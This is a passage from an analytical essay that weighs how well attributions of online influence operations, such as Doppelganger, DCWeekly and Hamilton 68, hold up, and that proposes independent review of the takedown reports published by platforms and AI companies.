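The profiles of two fake writers used photographs of real pro-Russian journalists and linked to those journalists' own contact details. Linvill and Warren suggested that both journalists might have appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site, and did not treat the profiles as proof that they worked for the operation.

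Later evidence supported the link to Dougan more firmly than the link to a sponsor. The security company Recorded Future (2024) reports that Dougan responded to a New York Times article about similar new sites by saying that he owned the domains and denying that they were a Russian influence operation. His admission of ownership is good evidence that he was the operator, because it was against his own interest. The newspaper had linked the sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, but Recorded Future found no evidence of that beyond the sites' promotion of a foundation that Prigozhin had once financed.

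TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (2025) reports that Recorded Future had by then gone further, judging that Dougan very likely ran the network with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Wack and colleagues call DCWeekly "state-backed" in their title, but the 2023 investigation had found only "likely links" to the Russian government. The public traces from 2021 do not by themselves justify calling it "state-backed".

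### Doppelganger

The best-known attribution to survive a severe test is that of Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers. Outside investigators who examined it in 2022 found that one operator controlled the cloned domains, that some of the domains came from a Russian registrar, and that the fake videos were made on computers with Russian settings. They declined to name the operator. That December, Meta (2022) linked the network to Structura National Technologies, a Russian IT firm, and the Social Design Agency, a Russian political consultancy.

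Almost two years later, the US Justice Department published an affidavit to support seizing 32 domains. Packet Storm reports that the affidavit quoted internal documents and named the same two companies, along with the organisation ANO Dialog. In the same month, European news outlets, including Germany's Süddeutsche Zeitung and Estonia's Delfi, reported on a large leak of files from the Social Design Agency.

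These sources are much better evidence than another analysis of the cloned websites would have been. Meta had inferred the companies' role from activity on its own service, while the documents recorded what the contractors planned and reported to one another. The affidavit also described direction by the Russian presidential administration, which Meta's update had not established. But an affidavit presents one side's case, and no trial has tested this one. If the leaked files and the documents in the affidavit came from the same source, they should count as only one confirmation.

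Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, read the leaked files and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency exaggerated its success and cited Western exposure of its work as proof. The files are therefore good evidence of who did the work, but not of how effective it was.

EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* collects reports on several other operations that the same companies allegedly ran, but each of those attributions needs its own evidence. Meta's success with Doppelganger also doesn't show how often takedown reports are right in general, because leaks and indictments tend to concern large campaigns that went on for years. If a company blames the wrong firm for a small campaign, there may be no files that could leak and expose the mistake.

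### Two disputed lists of Russian accounts

In February 2019, Twitter changed its attribution of 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela. This is a more worrying test, because Twitter had made the mistake despite having log-in records that outsiders lack. Twitter deserves credit for announcing the correction itself, but outsiders could not fully check either attribution. OpenAI's lower rating for "Stop News", by contrast, followed findings from VIGINUM and other outside researchers, who could examine the websites.

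Outside researchers can make the same kind of mistake with less evidence. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched the Hamilton 68 dashboard. It showed the most popular hashtags and links among about 600 Twitter accounts that the project connected with Russian influence efforts. The project did not publish the list of accounts, but journalists still cited the dashboard when they wrote that "Russian bots" were promoting particular hashtags.

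Twitter's staff reconstructed the dashboard's list of accounts from its requests for data. In internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023, Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots" and complained that the list included real people. Taibbi called the dashboard a fraud. The Alliance replied that it had always said some of the accounts belonged to people who merely echoed Russian themes, and that the press had ignored this.

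The Alliance did warn in its published explanations that the list mixed Russian-controlled accounts with others, which supports part of its defence. But nobody could see which accounts were which, so readers could not tell whether a popular hashtag came from Russian-controlled accounts or from ordinary Americans. Twitter's data could show where users logged in and whether software ran their accounts, but not why an American user kept repeating a story from RT. The Alliance could have reduced the damage much earlier by publishing the list, and Twitter could have done so by making its doubts public. In 2019 the Alliance replaced the dashboard with one that follows openly state-linked accounts, which anyone can check.

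### How independent the checkers are

An outside check is useful if the person doing it could have found that the company was wrong. Many checks do not meet this condition.

Some outside investigators depend on the company's money. In 2018 Facebook became one of the Atlantic Council's largest donors, and the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab was by then one of the groups that received Facebook's data before takedowns. The lab's investigators published their own evidence, which matters more than who paid them, but a lab that needs both funding and data from a company has reasons to avoid a public dispute with it. Security companies have a different interest. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes Doppelganger as a "professionally managed influence apparatus", and DomainTools sells the kind of domain data that such an analysis requires.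 That is a reason to test the report's list of domains, which others can do, and to give less weight to how it characterizes the operation.

People also move between the organisations. Nimmo worked at the Atlantic Council's lab, Graphika and Meta before OpenAI, so investigators who check his work may be former colleagues who learned the same methods. Their experience helps them spot a bad match, but it also makes them more likely to share his assumptions.

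Access can constrain outside researchers more than money does. When Meta let academics study its platforms during the 2020 US election, it did not pay them and agreed not to block their findings. Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed to observe it, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff handled the data and knew what the researchers could ask for.

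Takedown data raise a simpler version of the same problem. If a platform gives a research group 60 accounts, the group can use their posts to describe the campaign in detail. But it can't tell from those posts that the platform left out 40 other accounts, and it may not notice that three of the 60 belong to genuine residents. To find such errors, it would need the platform's log-in records and a set of accounts that the platform considered but rejected.

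Several organisations can also appear to confirm the same finding when each has checked a different part of it. OpenAI reported on a fake geopolitical commentator called "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose articles praised Russia. ADF Magazine reports that Code for Africa, a network of African journalists and technologists, built on that case by confirming that Godsin did not exist and finding 38 articles that had appeared 73 times on at least 27 websites in eight countries. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages from a network that promoted the articles, and said the network originated in Russia.

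Code for Africa's work adds to the evidence because it could examine the websites itself and could have found OpenAI wrong about them. But the proof that Godsin was invented does not show who invented him, so readers still rely on the two companies for the claim of Russian origin.

Citations can make a claim look independently confirmed when no one has done new work. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* supports the view that AI had less effect on the 2024 elections than people feared by citing Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had written that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote. That figure covers all election-related use, so it provides little evidence about covert campaigns. If a later article cited Graphika as independent support for Anthropic, the reasoning would be circular, because Graphika relied partly on Anthropic. A checker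 should trace each citation back to whoever saw the accounts and count how many separate observers there were.

### Detectors marked by the platforms

Researchers usually score academic detectors against accounts that a platform has labelled, so the results still depend on the platform's judgement. Schneider and colleagues, for example, had to rely on Reddit's list of Russian trolls.

Suppose a platform labels 1,000 accounts as trolls and 100 of them are innocent. A perfect detector would flag only the 900 real trolls, so it would score 90% for the share of labeled trolls caught. A worse detector that had learned to repeat the platform's mistakes could score 100%, and researchers who saw only the scores would choose it.

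A study that used Twitter's uncorrected list would have had the wrong country for 228 accounts. The error might hardly have affected a detector that separates trolls from ordinary users, since Twitter still considered the accounts part of a covert operation. But a detector built to recognise Russian trolls could have learned to treat the habits of Venezuelan accounts as Russian.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a detector on operations confirmed by other evidence, such as leaked documents or a confession, but those sets are small. Training on one company's labels and testing on another's is a partial remedy, provided the two companies did not share a list.

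### Shared standards

Checks would be easier if investigators described operations the same way. Nimmo and Hutchins, both then at Meta, proposed a common model in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). It divides an operation into ten phases, from acquiring accounts to surviving a takedown, so that teams can compare findings and see where to interrupt the operation.

EU DisinfoLab promotes a different scheme, the Information Manipulation Set. A working group, whose report DFRLab lists, has developed it for practical use. Each set groups tools, habits and resources that investigators believe belong to the same actor. Investigators can add new cases to a set before they know who the actor is, so they do not have to guess which government is responsible. They could treat the network of 70 sites as such a set based on its shared deployment, and decide separately whether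 to attribute it to LKM.

Both schemes would complement Pamment and Smith's attribution framework and make contradictions easier to notice, but neither shows whether the evidence is true. A company could fill in all ten phases and still have misread the invoice that led it to an agency. Once several organisations file their cases under a common label, an early mistake about the first case can also spread to the rest.

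### An independent review body

To verify an attribution, someone outside the company has to see the private evidence. Laws on researcher access may eventually make this possible for platforms, but are unlikely to do so for chatbots. The alternative is a standing body of outside reviewers.

Proposals for outside checks on attribution predate AI takedown reports. In 2017 the RAND Corporation proposed a global consortium to investigate who was behind major cyberattacks, in a study commissioned by Microsoft. Technical experts and academics would have run it, with no formal representation for governments, so that a country accused of an attack could not dismiss the finding as a rival's propaganda. No such body has taken on that role. Companies and governments had reasons to keep their evidence private, and an accused state had little reason to accept the finding.

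A narrower body might be more practical. It would need only to read the evidence behind a published case and report whether it supported each of the company's claims as worded. For the ferry port case, reviewers could examine the invoice and the payment card and report that the evidence supports common control well, supports the attribution to the agency, and does not show direction by the neighbouring government. The company would not have to release any prompt. Reviewers could do the same for LKM, whose link to the Claude account outsiders cannot check using public evidence.

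In 2022 Meta published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found the figures in one of Meta's content moderation reports fairly stated. Such checks are useful, but an accountant can recalculate a total more easily than judge whether two fake personas had the same owner. Meta also paid EY, as companies generally pay their auditors. Each company would have less influence over the reviewers if the reviews were funded by a levy on all the companies and the reviewers chose the cases.

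If a company submits its best cases, the reviewers will approve nearly all of them and readers will learn little. Reviewers should draw cases at random, including some that the company decided not to publish, which would also test whether it was holding back inconvenient ones. Even then, if they examined 20 cases and found no wrong attributions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 60 cases without an error to bring that limit down to 5%.

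Outside review faces serious objections. Reviewers would read the private conversations of users who might be innocent, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. An accused firm might sue the reviewers as well as the company. A review that took six months would come too late for an election, so companies would still have to publish first and accept a correction afterwards.

Political pressure may be the hardest problem. The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined major hacks and sharply criticized Microsoft in 2024. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A body that checked takedown reports could end as quickly if it depended on one government or university. Spreading its members and funding across several countries would make it harder to close. Companies could still refuse to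 show it their records unless a law or contract required them to.
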